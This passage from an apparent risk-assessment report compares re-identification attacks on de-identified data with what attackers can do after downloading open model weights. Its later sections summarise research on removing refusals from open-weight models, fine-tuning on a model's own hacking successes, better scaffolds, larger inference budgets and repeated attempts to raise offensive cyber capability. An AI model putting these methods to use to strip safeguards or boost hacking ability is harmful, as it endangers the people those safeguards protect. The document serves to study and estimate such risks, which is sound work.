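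Reconstructing individual records from the published tables of a national census remained a theoretical danger until software could solve the equations at that scale. The US Census Bureau attacked its own 2010 tables and first presented its method publicly in 2018, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) give the full account in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*.

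One example is a census block (the smallest area in the tables) in Jefferson County, Alabama, with 16 residents. One table lists only one man aged 67 to 69. Another, which covers only White residents, also lists one man in that age range. A third shows that nobody on the block is Hispanic. The man must therefore be White and not Hispanic, though no table gives all these details together. Applying the same reasoning with the other tables determines all 16 records.

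The bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census. Using 34 of its 180 sets of tables, Abowd and colleagues rebuilt a record for each of the 308.7 million residents, with block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. For 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, they proved that only one set of records fitted the tables when ages were grouped into 38 bands. That proof needs no confidential data, so an outsider would know which blocks had come out exactly. (The records match the bureau's internal file after it had swapped some households between areas to protect them.)

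The rebuilt records have no names, so an attacker needs a file of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates to add them. When a person in that file matches a record on block, sex and age, the attacker also learns the person's probable race and ethnicity.

Critics doubted that this was a real threat. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, examined an earlier version in which 46.48% of the rebuilt records matched someone on the same block in exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. In their simulation of 10,000 blocks, a random combination of age and sex matched a resident 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right in 77.8% of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives a 40.9% match rate from guessing alone, not far below the bureau's result. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination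 of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, added that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each giving people different identities.

Abowd and colleagues concede part of this. When they used commercial data for the names, their attack gave the correct race and ethnicity for 68.5 million people, fewer than the 76.3 million they got by guessing the most common combination on each block. But that guess is almost always wrong for people who differ from their neighbours in race or ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues looked at 3.4 million such people, each the only resident of their sex and age band in a block with a single solution. With accurate outside data, the attack produced an answer for 2.4 million of them and was right 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the guess.

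The proof that only one solution exists also answers Muralidhar's objection for those blocks, but only for age bands. Exact ages were much less certain. When exact age had to match, 46.6% of the rebuilt records agreed with the original census responses, compared with 91.9% when the age band was enough. The critics are right that the attack told an outsider little about most Americans. For a minority, it revealed information the tables were supposed to hide, though the experiment recovered only race and ethnicity, which neighbours often know anyway.

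The experiment also shows the effect of auxiliary data alone, because the researchers changed only the file of names and not the tables or the method. With commercial data bought between 2009 and 2011, they correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of 560,000 of these unusual residents. That number rose to 2.3 million when they used names, addresses and ages from the census responses themselves. Precision was about 95% both times. No outsider had the census file, so the higher figure is the worst case, but *Confidentiality Protection* notes that better commercial data than the bureau used was already on sale in 2010.

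### Repairs and the attacks that followed

Swapping households more often would not have solved the bureau's problem. When Abowd and colleagues swapped half of all households, the attack was still right about 78% of the time for the unusual residents it could match. The system the bureau adopted for 2020, which adds random noise under a mathematical limit called differential privacy, cut this to about 22%, close to the accuracy of guessing in proportion to each block's population. Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department banned the bureau from protecting its statistics with noise. Dwork (2026), a pioneer of differential privacy, writes in *An American privacy emergency* that the order leaves the bureau with techniques from the early 1970s. Dwork wrote the piece to rally opposition to the order.

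The repairs to k-anonymity followed the same sequence of defence and attack. Narayanan and colleagues describe an attacker who can narrow a patient Alice's medical record down only to a group of ten, which is what k-anonymity with k = 10 is meant to ensure. If all ten patients have liver cancer, the attacker learns Alice's diagnosis without knowing which record is hers.

A later rule, l-diversity, requires each group to contain at least l different diagnoses. In its simplest form with l = 2, a group of nine liver cancer patients and one flu patient passes, yet the attacker can be 90% sure that Alice has liver cancer. Another rule, t-closeness, requires the mix of diagnoses in each group to stay within a distance t of the mix in the whole file. If only 1% of all patients have liver cancer, that group fails. But t-closeness also blurs how disease varies with age or place, which is often what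 researchers want to learn from the data.

None of these rules accounts for other releases. Suppose Alice visited two hospitals, and each published a file that meets the rules. An attacker who knows her age and district can find her group of ten in each file. If both hospitals recorded the same illness for her, and liver cancer is the only diagnosis in both groups, the attacker learns that she has it, which neither file would have revealed alone. The rules also assume a table with known columns. Lermen and colleagues point out that k-anonymity was not designed for attacks on free text, where any remark might be a clue.

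### Why the future risk is unknowable

Publishers often estimate the probability that someone will re-identify a record. Narayanan and colleagues argue that this estimate cannot account for future attacks when the de-identification is ad hoc (the publisher removes or blurs details without a mathematical guarantee). To calculate the probability, the publisher has to assume what every possible attacker knows and can do. Later data releases and new techniques can make those assumptions false, and nobody can predict all such changes.

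Their main example is the Heritage Health Prize, a contest to predict patients' future health from insurance claims. The team that de-identified the data estimated the probability of re-identifying a person at 0.84%. The team assumed, among other things, that an attacker would not know the order of a patient's claims, such as whether a heart attack came before a broken arm. Narayanan assumed instead that the attacker knew the year of each visit, and calculated that up to 12.5% of the patients were vulnerable. Both assumptions were plausible, but Narayanan's gave a figure about 15 times as high.

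No large public file of hospital visits existed at the time of the contest, so a mass attack was unlikely. In 2014, a US government agency published detailed Medicare payment records with doctors' names, addresses and services. These did not expose the contest data because they covered a different year and gave no visit dates. A similar release for the years the contest data covered could have linked contest records to particular doctors, and the team that estimated the risk had no control over what the government would publish. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that such estimates are at best weak lower bounds on the risk.

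Defenders of de-identification reply that blurring works. In US census data from 2000, ZIP code, sex and full date of birth singled out 63.3% of people. Replacing the full date with the month and year reduced this to 4.2%, and using only the year reduced it to 0.2%. Narayanan and colleagues accept that blurring lowers this risk, but point out that real files have other columns an attacker can use. They also reject fixing each weakness as it appears, because someone who already holds a detailed dataset gains nothing by replacing it with a blurrier one, whereas software users install a security patch to protect themselves.

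In *Practical Approaches to Big Data Privacy Over Time*, Altman, Wood and colleagues (2016) judge that data becomes slightly less identifiable as it ages, because people move and change and old outside records become harder to find. Old facts may also do less harm when they come out. But they add that new methods of analysis and the digitisation of old paper records, such as arrest files, can make old data easier to identify, and that DNA hardly changes.

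The argument that the risk is unknowable is therefore strongest for files with many details about each person, such as film ratings, genomes or medical histories. Narayanan and colleagues limit their claim about lower bounds to data of this kind. A file with three coarse columns gives later attackers much less information. Even when the exact probability for a detailed file is unknown, some values are more likely than others, and past attacks give some indication of how often releases fail.

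## How often de-identified releases have been broken in practice

Famous breaks show that an attack is possible, but a publisher deciding whether to release a file also needs to know how often attacks succeed. Researchers who collected the published attacks have reported success rates from 26% of records to less than one in a million, mainly because they divided by different totals.

### Fourteen published attacks

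*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) searched three databases of medical and computing papers up to October 2010. The review screened 1,498 articles from the databases and 24 from other sources, and kept only those that reported re-identifying actual people. It excluded risk estimates, simulations that identified nobody and attacks on genetic data. Fourteen attacks remained, six of them on health data. Researchers carried out eleven of the 14 to demonstrate or measure a risk.

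The review could calculate the share of records re-identified for eleven attacks. The average was 26% (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 47.8%). For health data alone, it was 34% (interval 0% to 74%).

The average re-identification rate across the eleven attacks gives small files about as much weight as huge ones. An expert witness in a court case over a cancer registry identified 18 of 20 patients (90%), and another team identified 2,400 of 4.4 million people (0.05%). Together, the attacks re-identified about 11,200 of 5.2 million records, or 0.2%, far below the average. The median attack re-identified 4% of records.

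El Emam and his co-authors also checked whether each file met either of the two de-identification standards in US health privacy law. The Safe Harbor standard requires the publisher to remove or blur 18 kinds of identifying detail. The other requires a statistical expert to document that the risk of re-identification is very low. Only two of the 14 attacks targeted data that met either standard. The Massachusetts insurance records, the AOL logs and the Netflix ratings met neither, although the Massachusetts release came before the standards existed.

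One of the two attacks, on a sample of UK census records, produced eight confirmed matches but no clear rate. The US health department commissioned the other, a test of Safe Harbor. *Review of Commissioned Re-identification Attacks*, by Branson, Good and colleagues, describes how the testers compared 15,000 hospital admissions with a marketing company's file of 30,000 people. They found possible matches for 20 patients, two of them correct. Two out of 15,000 is 0.013%, a figure that defenders of de-identification often quote.

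The 0.013% figure comes from one marketing file and a few basic details, such as age, sex and marital status. *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* reports that attackers correctly named 8 of 32 participants (25%) from one community in an environmental health study. The data included exact birth years, which Safe Harbor allows. The sample is small, but the result shows that meeting the standard does not guarantee a rate near 0.013%.

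The 2011 review concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge how well de-identification works. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) disclosed an interest missing from the review's original statement of competing interests: El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a de-identification company. All four authors also did consulting work on de-identification. Readers can check the review's counts against the original papers, but deciding which data was properly de-identified took judgement, and Privacy Analytics stood to benefit from the finding that such data resisted re-identification well.

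### 268 people out of 327 million

Barth-Jones (2016), in *Why a Systems-Science Perspective is Needed to Better Inform Data Privacy*, counted 268 people re-identified in eleven well-known attacks, out of 327 million "opportunities", or about one in 1.2 million. He counted four people out of 1.25 million for the Massachusetts, AOL and Netflix releases combined.

This denominator includes people nobody tried to identify. Sweeney was looking for one governor, and the New York Times reporters stopped after confirming one AOL user. For the Netflix attack, El Emam and his co-authors counted two matches out of 50 people, or 4%, but dividing by every subscriber in the file gives 0.0004%.

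Barth-Jones's count of 268 people also leaves out some whom an attacker could easily have identified. His sources include the analysis of passengers in the New York taxi data, which covered about 173 million trips in a year. Anyone could also have identified the driver of every trip, but the count cannot include the drivers, because 268 people would have had to average more than 600,000 trips each that year.

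The success rate of an attack on hospital records from Washington State depends heavily on the denominator. A researcher correctly matched 35 of 81 news stories about people in hospital to records in the state's data, a success rate of 43%. Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, and El Emam point out in *De-identification Protocols* (2014) that the file held about 600,000 records, which makes the rate 0.0058%. Neither figure is the risk to an ordinary patient. People in the news are unusually easy to find, so 43% is probably too high. The lower figure counts every patient the researcher did not look for as someone she could not have found.

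Barth-Jones separates the two parts of the risk:

P(re-identification) = P(attempt) × P(success, if someone attempts it).

A published attack can provide evidence of how likely an attempt is to succeed, but only for people like those the attacker chose. The chance that someone makes an attempt depends on who wants the data and why. The two chances are linked, since attackers prefer files they expect to break.

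*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) shows the same difference between rates. It reports several sets of results in which between 0% and 64% of the identifications that testers submitted counted as hits. As a share of the population, the hits came to less than 0.0005%.

Barth-Jones warns that his count does not show that the risk is very small, especially for data without modern protection. He was answering the law professor Paul Ohm, who had written that scientists could often re-identify people with "astonishing ease". The count is a fair reply to "often", since most of these attacks named only a few people, but it is a much poorer guide to how many people a determined attacker could have named.

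### The dispute over "properly" de-identified data

In June 2014 Cavoukian and Daniel Castro, of the technology policy think tank ITIF, published a defence of de-identification. According to ITIF's *Setting the Record Straight* (2014), they argued that commentators had exaggerated the research on attacks, and that properly de-identified data was much less risky than the public had heard. They worried that publishers would stop sharing useful data, or share it without de-identifying it.

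Narayanan and Felten (2014) replied in *No silver bullet* that "there is no evidence that de-identification works either in theory or in practice" against someone trying to defeat it. They objected to calculating risk from demonstrations, as Cavoukian and Castro had done when they said the Netflix attack identified only 0.0004% of users. They compared this to seeing a video of a hacked car security system and wrongly dismissing the danger because the other million cars were still untouched. They added that Cavoukian and Castro had mostly ignored attackers with private knowledge, such as a spouse or a data broker.

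In *De-Identification*, El Emam and Arbuckle rejected the comparison between re-identification and hacking. They argued that a hack that works on one system works on every copy, whereas an attacker who identifies one record may not be able to identify the rest.

Which side is right depends on why each attack worked. Hashing every possible licence number exposed all the taxi drivers at once, as a hack would. Weld was easy to find partly because television had covered his collapse. The Netflix attack is closer to the taxi case, because simulations showed that it would work on nearly every subscriber, given a few facts about each.

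The two sides also disagreed about what the broken releases proved. In ITIF's *Meet the New "De-Identification Deniers"* (2014), Castro compared the taxi attack to a burglar entering a house with an unlocked door. He added that organisations such as Pew regularly publish survey data, and that he knew of no case of anyone re-identifying it.

This defence is circular if people call data "properly" de-identified only until someone breaks it. El Emam's review avoids the problem by using fixed standards, but perhaps few of the files that hospitals and states release meet them. Cavoukian and El Emam cite a survey of 33 US states that released hospital discharge data. Only three met the health privacy standards in every field, so even if those standards worked perfectly, they would not have protected patients in the other 30.

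The two sides disagreed less about files with many details about each person. Cavoukian and Castro accepted that such data might need strict legal agreements as well as de-identification. Narayanan and Felten replied that most useful data is now of this kind. The average subscriber in the Netflix file, for example, had 213 dated ratings. Cavoukian and El Emam conceded that no effective method existed for de-identifying genetic data.

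They also drew opposite conclusions from the Heritage Health Prize, whose organisers had hired Narayanan to attack the data before release. El Emam and Arbuckle stressed that he identified nobody. They objected that his estimate that 12.5% of patients were vulnerable assumed an attacker who knew seven of a patient's diagnosis codes. A neighbour is unlikely to know that many, but an insurer could. They had also compared the data with California hospital records and found very few matches. These failed attempts are evidence that de-identification can work against particular attackers, so Narayanan and Felten's claim that there is "no evidence" goes too far. However, they do not show how well the data would withstand other methods or comparison with other records.

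### Attacks that nobody reports

Published cases leave out an unknown number of successful attacks. Academic journals usually require a new method, so Narayanan and colleagues expect the first use of a technique to be published and most later uses to go unreported. Narayanan and Felten add that reviewers regularly reject attacks for being too simple. They thought the taxi attack would make a good undergraduate exercise but was far from publishable.

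People with bad motives have even less reason to publish their attacks. El Emam and his co-authors mention an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find his customers in a cancer registry. An organization that discovered such an attack on data it had released might also prefer not to disclose it.

Failed attacks go unreported too, which inflates the published average success rate. El Emam and his co-authors calculated that 23 unpublished attacks with a 10% success rate would significantly lower their 26% average, and that 65 with a 30% success rate would significantly raise it. They considered numbers like these plausible in most of the cases they tried.

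The published record also can't show how often attacks succeed, because nobody knows how many releases attackers have tried to break. Suppose publishers have released 1,000 de-identified files, and researchers have reported breaking ten. If attackers tried all 1,000 and reported every success, they broke 1% of the files they tried. If they tried only 50 and reported half their successes, they broke 20 of the 50, or 40%.

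### What later reviews add

Later reviews found more attacks but did not reliably establish how often releases are broken. Henriksen-Bulmer and Jeary, in *Re-Identification Attacks*, searched 10,873 database entries and found 55 successful attacks, 40 of them published since 2009. They counted only successes, and one person did all the screening. The increase may reflect growing interest among researchers as much as growing risk. WhisperLab's *De-identification guideline* (2020) covers 60 broken datasets and concludes that better methods already in the literature might have prevented most of the breaks. This supports Cavoukian and Castro's complaint about poor practice, but it also suggests that publishers often fail to use the methods that work.

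Published attacks on health data remain rare. *Global healthcare fairness* (Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues, 2022), which argues for more data sharing, searched five years of US news coverage to September 2021. Of 186 stories about re-identification, 23 discussed an actual case, and none of those cases involved health data. The researchers reason that more known cases would have made the news, but a news search cannot count attacks that stayed secret. *De-Anonymization of Health Data* (Aguelal and Palmieri) narrowed 1,170 papers to 17 with measured results. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues, 2026) found so few attempts on patient data that it widened its review to other kinds of data. Its search ended in November 2024, before the attacks with AI agents published in 2026.

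Commissioned tests are more informative because the testers choose the targets in advance and can report failures. Branson and colleagues, including El Emam, reviewed tests on data that had met a known standard or guideline.

| Data attacked | What the testers used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from the 2001 UK census | A government labour survey | 51 of 2,234 checkable matches correct (2.3%) |
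| UK Labour Force Survey | Information on the web | 6 of 50 sampled records identified (12%) |
| UK Labour Force Survey | The web and a commercial database | 14 of 50 sampled records identified (28%) |
| A file on more than 2 million people | A purchased file on 700,000 people | Probability of a successful match below 0.005% |
| UK household energy data, 50,000 records | Attempts by postgraduate students | No household identified |
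| Heritage Health Prize, 113,000 patients | Several methods | Nobody identified |

Matching whole files against each other rarely worked, but testers who focused on a few people did much better. In a test on another UK household survey, adding one variable, a classification of each person's neighbourhood, raised confirmed matches from 2 to 18.

Personal knowledge also helped. When 18 volunteers from the UK statistical agency tried to identify people in tables from the 2011 census, they made more than 50 claims, nearly all about people they already knew. Most of the claims were wrong, but the volunteers did best with family members and others in their own household.

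### What the counts can support

One confirmed break proves that an attack can work on at least some records. A failed test is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If ten independent teams attack a file and all fail, the result is still compatible with each team having had a 26% chance of success, at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.74^10 is about 5%. The calculation assumes that future attackers will be no better than the ten teams.

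None of these rates can be applied unchanged to AI models. Most measure the share of records an attacker identified or the share of guesses that were right, and a model's weights contain no list of people to identify. A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to know the chance that anyone will ever extract a dangerous ability from them, which depends on the most successful attacker. The closest equivalent for data would be the share of releases that someone eventually broke, which no review has been able to estimate.

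## What attackers can change or add once they hold the weights

Someone who has downloaded a model can remove its refusals, train it further, build better tools and software around it, or give it more computation for each task. They can also get help from newer models or try many times. Everyone else with a copy can do the same and share what works. These methods differ in what they require, what limits them, and what they improve. For example, removing refusals makes a model more willing to comply, while fine-tuning can make it more skilled.

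### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare, because ten more points on a maths exam may be worth more or less than ten more points on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them all into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. The calculation has four steps:

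1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, but with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, and 52% when it can use a search engine. If each doubling of training compute adds 5 points, matching that 12-point improvement takes 12/5 = 2.4 doublings, so the gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 2^2.4, or about 5.3. If each doubling adds only 3 points, the same improvement takes four doublings and the gain is 16. A large gain can therefore mean that the enhancement is powerful or that extra training does little to raise the model's score on that test.

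Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, which often gave only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored the much larger GPT-3 on several tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

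| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
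| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They estimated that the computing for GPT-4's training cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, and the cheapest enhancements, at under 0.01%, would cost less than $5,000.

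These gains are narrower than they look from the numbers, because a tool such as a calculator helps with arithmetic, while more training compute helps with almost everything. Davidson and colleagues also could not say how much several enhancements would add when combined. Their figures come from research published up to 2023, often on models with little training beyond the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text.

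### A model that its developer had already trained well

In March 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, published an experiment that separated the developer's improvements to a model from later ones. It used 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a simple website and answering questions that require web searches. With the same simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. OpenAI's post-training (the fine-tuning a developer does after initial training) helped about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

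METR then tried to improve on the 30% by giving the model tools for browsing, editing files and organising its reasoning. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Both figures had a margin of error of about 6 points.

OpenAI had apparently already made most of the easy improvements. METR tentatively concluded that a model competently fine-tuned to act as an agent is hard to improve dramatically. A developer that publishes a well-trained agent has already made many of the easy gains and counted them in its own tests, whereas one that publishes raw weights leaves those gains to whoever downloads them.

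METR had less freedom than someone who holds the weights, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service. It also did not train the model on examples of people doing the tasks. The tasks were not particularly dangerous, and a model may have more room to improve on skills that its developer had no reason to train. However, METR spent only a day or two on instructions for the raw model, so the 5% is probably too low and OpenAI's contribution somewhat overstated.

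### Removing refusals

Refusals are the easiest thing to change. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit security research group, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). Only one person has to do this for each model, because others can then download the altered copy.

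Removing refusals can help an attacker only with questions the model declined to answer. It does not correct the model's wrong answers, and it brings no further benefit once the model refuses nothing.

Developers are working on safeguards that survive fine-tuning. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) believes that model safeguards in general have improved significantly over two years, but that progress on open-weight models has been more limited.

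### Further training on chosen material

To improve a model's skill by fine-tuning, an attacker needs examples of the task done well, and the model itself can sometimes supply them. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model, on exercises from a hacking competition for high school students. In each exercise, the player has to find a hidden piece of text. The model attempted 54 practice exercises, and the researchers fine-tuned it on its 33 successful runs. It then did better on 36 exercises it had not trained on, although nobody had given it any new information about hacking.

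After ten passes through the 33 runs, the model did better on the practice exercises with a single attempt than it had after five. But its attempts had become more alike, and it found fewer solutions when it could try an exercise many times.

This kind of training also needs some successes to start from, and it can fail when there are too few. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), two Llama models from 2024 got worse after a standard training method was used on questions that require combining several facts. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 4.0% to 2.1% and the larger one's from 6.6% to 5.6%. The paper's new method searches more thoroughly for correct answers to train on, by splicing together parts of different attempts and breaking each problem into smaller goals that software can check separately. It produced consistent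 gains on tasks where the standard methods failed. A tester in 2024 could have tried further training, seen no improvement and wrongly concluded that the models had reached their limit.

Post-training by a company with more resources can do much more. In 2026 the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo, in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, compared how well several open-weight models found software flaws. Two of them, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, share a base model but differ in post-training. GLM-5.1 stood out, matching Anthropic's closed model Opus on every target. Z.AI, which made both models, did the post-training itself, so the result indicates what was possible with that base model rather than what an ordinary attacker could add.

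### Better tools and scaffolds

Changing a scaffold (some researchers call it a harness) takes few resources because it requires no training. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a larger, newer model, Kimi K3, rewrite the scaffold around two small Qwen3.5 models without changing their weights. The task was to plan a multi-day trip using tools that look up flights, hotels and distances. A program scored each plan from 0 to 1, and a run that produced no plan scored 0. In each round, Kimi K3 read reports on earlier runs and proposed two changes, and the researchers kept the better one if it passed their checks. They also fine-tuned the small models on fewer than 100 of the successful runs from the improved scaffold.

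The table gives scores on 72 tasks not used during development. For the fine-tuned models, it shows the better of two training variants.

| Model | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold | Original scaffold, fine-tuned | Improved scaffold, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The smaller model had often repeated the same step or used up its allowance before finishing. With the better scaffold, the share of runs that delivered a plan rose from 55% to 90%, but many of those plans were still poor. On the tasks that the model could finish both with the full scaffold and without one, the average score rose by only about 0.02.

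Fine-tuning the larger model cut finished but poor plans from about a quarter of all runs to between 5% and 7%, but combining both enhancements was no better than fine-tuning alone. Anyone estimating the total effect of several enhancements therefore can't add or multiply the separate gains. Some models did not benefit at all, and rewriting the scaffold achieved nothing in three of the series of experiments that Tian and colleagues ran.

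Switching from one good scaffold to another often makes little difference for models that are already strong agents. In *RoadmapBench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran eleven models under two scaffolds on 115 programming tasks, each of which asked for the new features of a real software upgrade. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 39.1% of the tasks under one scaffold and 38.3% under the other, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 32.2% to 31.3%, a difference of one task for each model.

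*RoadmapBench* reports that weaker models' scores changed by 3 to 10 percentage points, but its results show a range of 0.8 to 7.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score changed most, from 18.3% to 10.4%, a difference of nine tasks. The scores of Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, two models far from the top, changed by only one task each. Every model attempted each task once, so chance could explain many of these differences.

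METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found something similar with commercial products. Claude Code and Codex are programming scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI have built with far more effort than most testers can put in. Neither seemed to do better than METR's own default scaffolds when tested with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The comparison measured time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need.

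Other results show that some strong models still depend on their scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models under three scaffolds on general office-style tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs that hit a software fault count as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by only 6 points. Before the experiment, Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, but the results did not support this.

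Part of the 28 points may come from the web tools rather than from how the scaffolds organised the work, because the scaffold that did worst with Opus used a different web tool from the other two. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and a model that can't reason at length by itself may gain more from a scaffold that makes it plan.

These findings are consistent if the gain from changing a scaffold depends mostly on how good the original was. METR's default scaffolds and the two in *RoadmapBench* were all competent, so swapping them could add little. If a tester's scaffold lacks a suitable tool or lets the model get stuck, a later attacker can gain a great deal by fixing that. Iozzo's comparison also supports this explanation, because the open-weight models trailed Opus on the harder targets and a good scaffold closed most of the gap.

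A scaffold also needs a capable model. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a procedure for finding software flaws. The procedure ran successfully on GLM-5.1, but a smaller, distilled model (one trained to imitate a larger model) could not run it at all. GLM-5.1 ran on Z.AI's hardware because the author had not managed to run the procedure on an ordinary workstation. An attacker who wants to avoid being observed would need powerful machines as well as the weights.

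### More inference compute

A model with the same weights and scaffold can achieve more when it is allowed to work for longer. Testers usually limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model can read and write. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, models could use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at a hacking task. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The average run cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

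The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens),

so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, b. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. An attacker can afford the early gains easily, but later ones soon become expensive.

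Tests with low token limits are most likely to miss a model's ability to do long tasks, because models need more tokens for work that would take a person longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

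Models need some help to use very large token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes tests with budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens, 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount. When a model's record of its work grew too long for it to read at once, the software replaced the older part with a summary. The model could also submit up to 999 answers, either improving its last one or starting over.

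Someone who holds an older model can't expect to gain as much from a larger token budget as someone with a newer one. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. In the AISI and Irregular tests, models released before November 2025 gained less from large budgets than newer ones did. Those tests gave the models similar help with long records, so the difference probably came mostly from the weights.

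The benefit of extra inference compute also depends on the task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, going beyond a model's usual compute budget did not help any of the models. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or testing an attack. A model usually can't check its advice on a laboratory protocol until somebody runs the experiment. Extra compute is therefore likely to improve a model's hacking more than its help with biological work.

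Gains from spending more on computation depend more directly on time than gains from other sources. As the price of computation falls, people can afford budgets that would have been too expensive when the developer published the weights. Testers can already anticipate this by running a few tests at a higher budget and checking whether the score is still rising.

### Help from newer models

An old model can learn from a newer one. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a small model on detailed explanations from a larger one improved it as much as about ten times the training compute would have, for 2.5% of the cost. In the trip-planning experiment, Kimi K3 rewrote the scaffold, doing the work of a skilled engineer. In both cases, the helping model doesn't have to do anything that looks dangerous, as long as the lessons concern general skills such as planning or programming.

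With the changes made by the helper, Kimi K3, both models got stuck less often, but the share of runs that ended in a finished but poor plan never fell. The reports Kimi K3 received did not explain why those plans had scored badly, so it had little basis for fixing them. The researchers had to fine-tune the weights to make further progress.

Attackers also have less reason to improve an old model if a newer open-weight model can do the dangerous task unaided, and they will probably use the newer one instead. Help from a newer model matters most when that model is available only on its developer's servers, with refusals and monitoring, and the old one runs on the attacker's machine. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help from their experiment because it would have made it harder to tell how much of the risk came from the released model.

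### Many attempts by many people

An attacker who can tell whether an attempt has succeeded can keep trying until one does. Wei and colleagues limited themselves to eight hours of computing time, costing less than $36, on one H100 AI chip. With the original scaffold and one attempt per exercise, the Qwen model solved 58% of the 36 test exercises. The best use of the budget raised this to over 81%. Having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, based on what had gone wrong, worked better than simply starting again.

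Extra attempts brought smaller and smaller gains. Giving the model more steps within one attempt also helped only up to a point, because it sometimes kept repeating the same command or reached the limit on how much text it could read at once.

Repeated attempts work only when failure has no consequences. An attacker can study a program on their own computer as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. When only one attempt is possible, the attacker has to improve the model beforehand on practice problems, which Wei and colleagues found took more computation.

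When many people hold the weights, each can try different methods, and the rest can copy whatever works. For example, anyone can now use the search method tested on the old Llama models without having to invent it, because its developers published both the code and the trained models. As with de-identified data, having more attackers also makes it more likely that at least one will succeed.

Some of the best reported results will be luck, however. Tian and colleagues give a limit for this effect. Suppose people test K versions of a scaffold, and each measured score contains random error with standard deviation s. If they keep the version with the highest score, that score will on average exceed the version's true performance by at most

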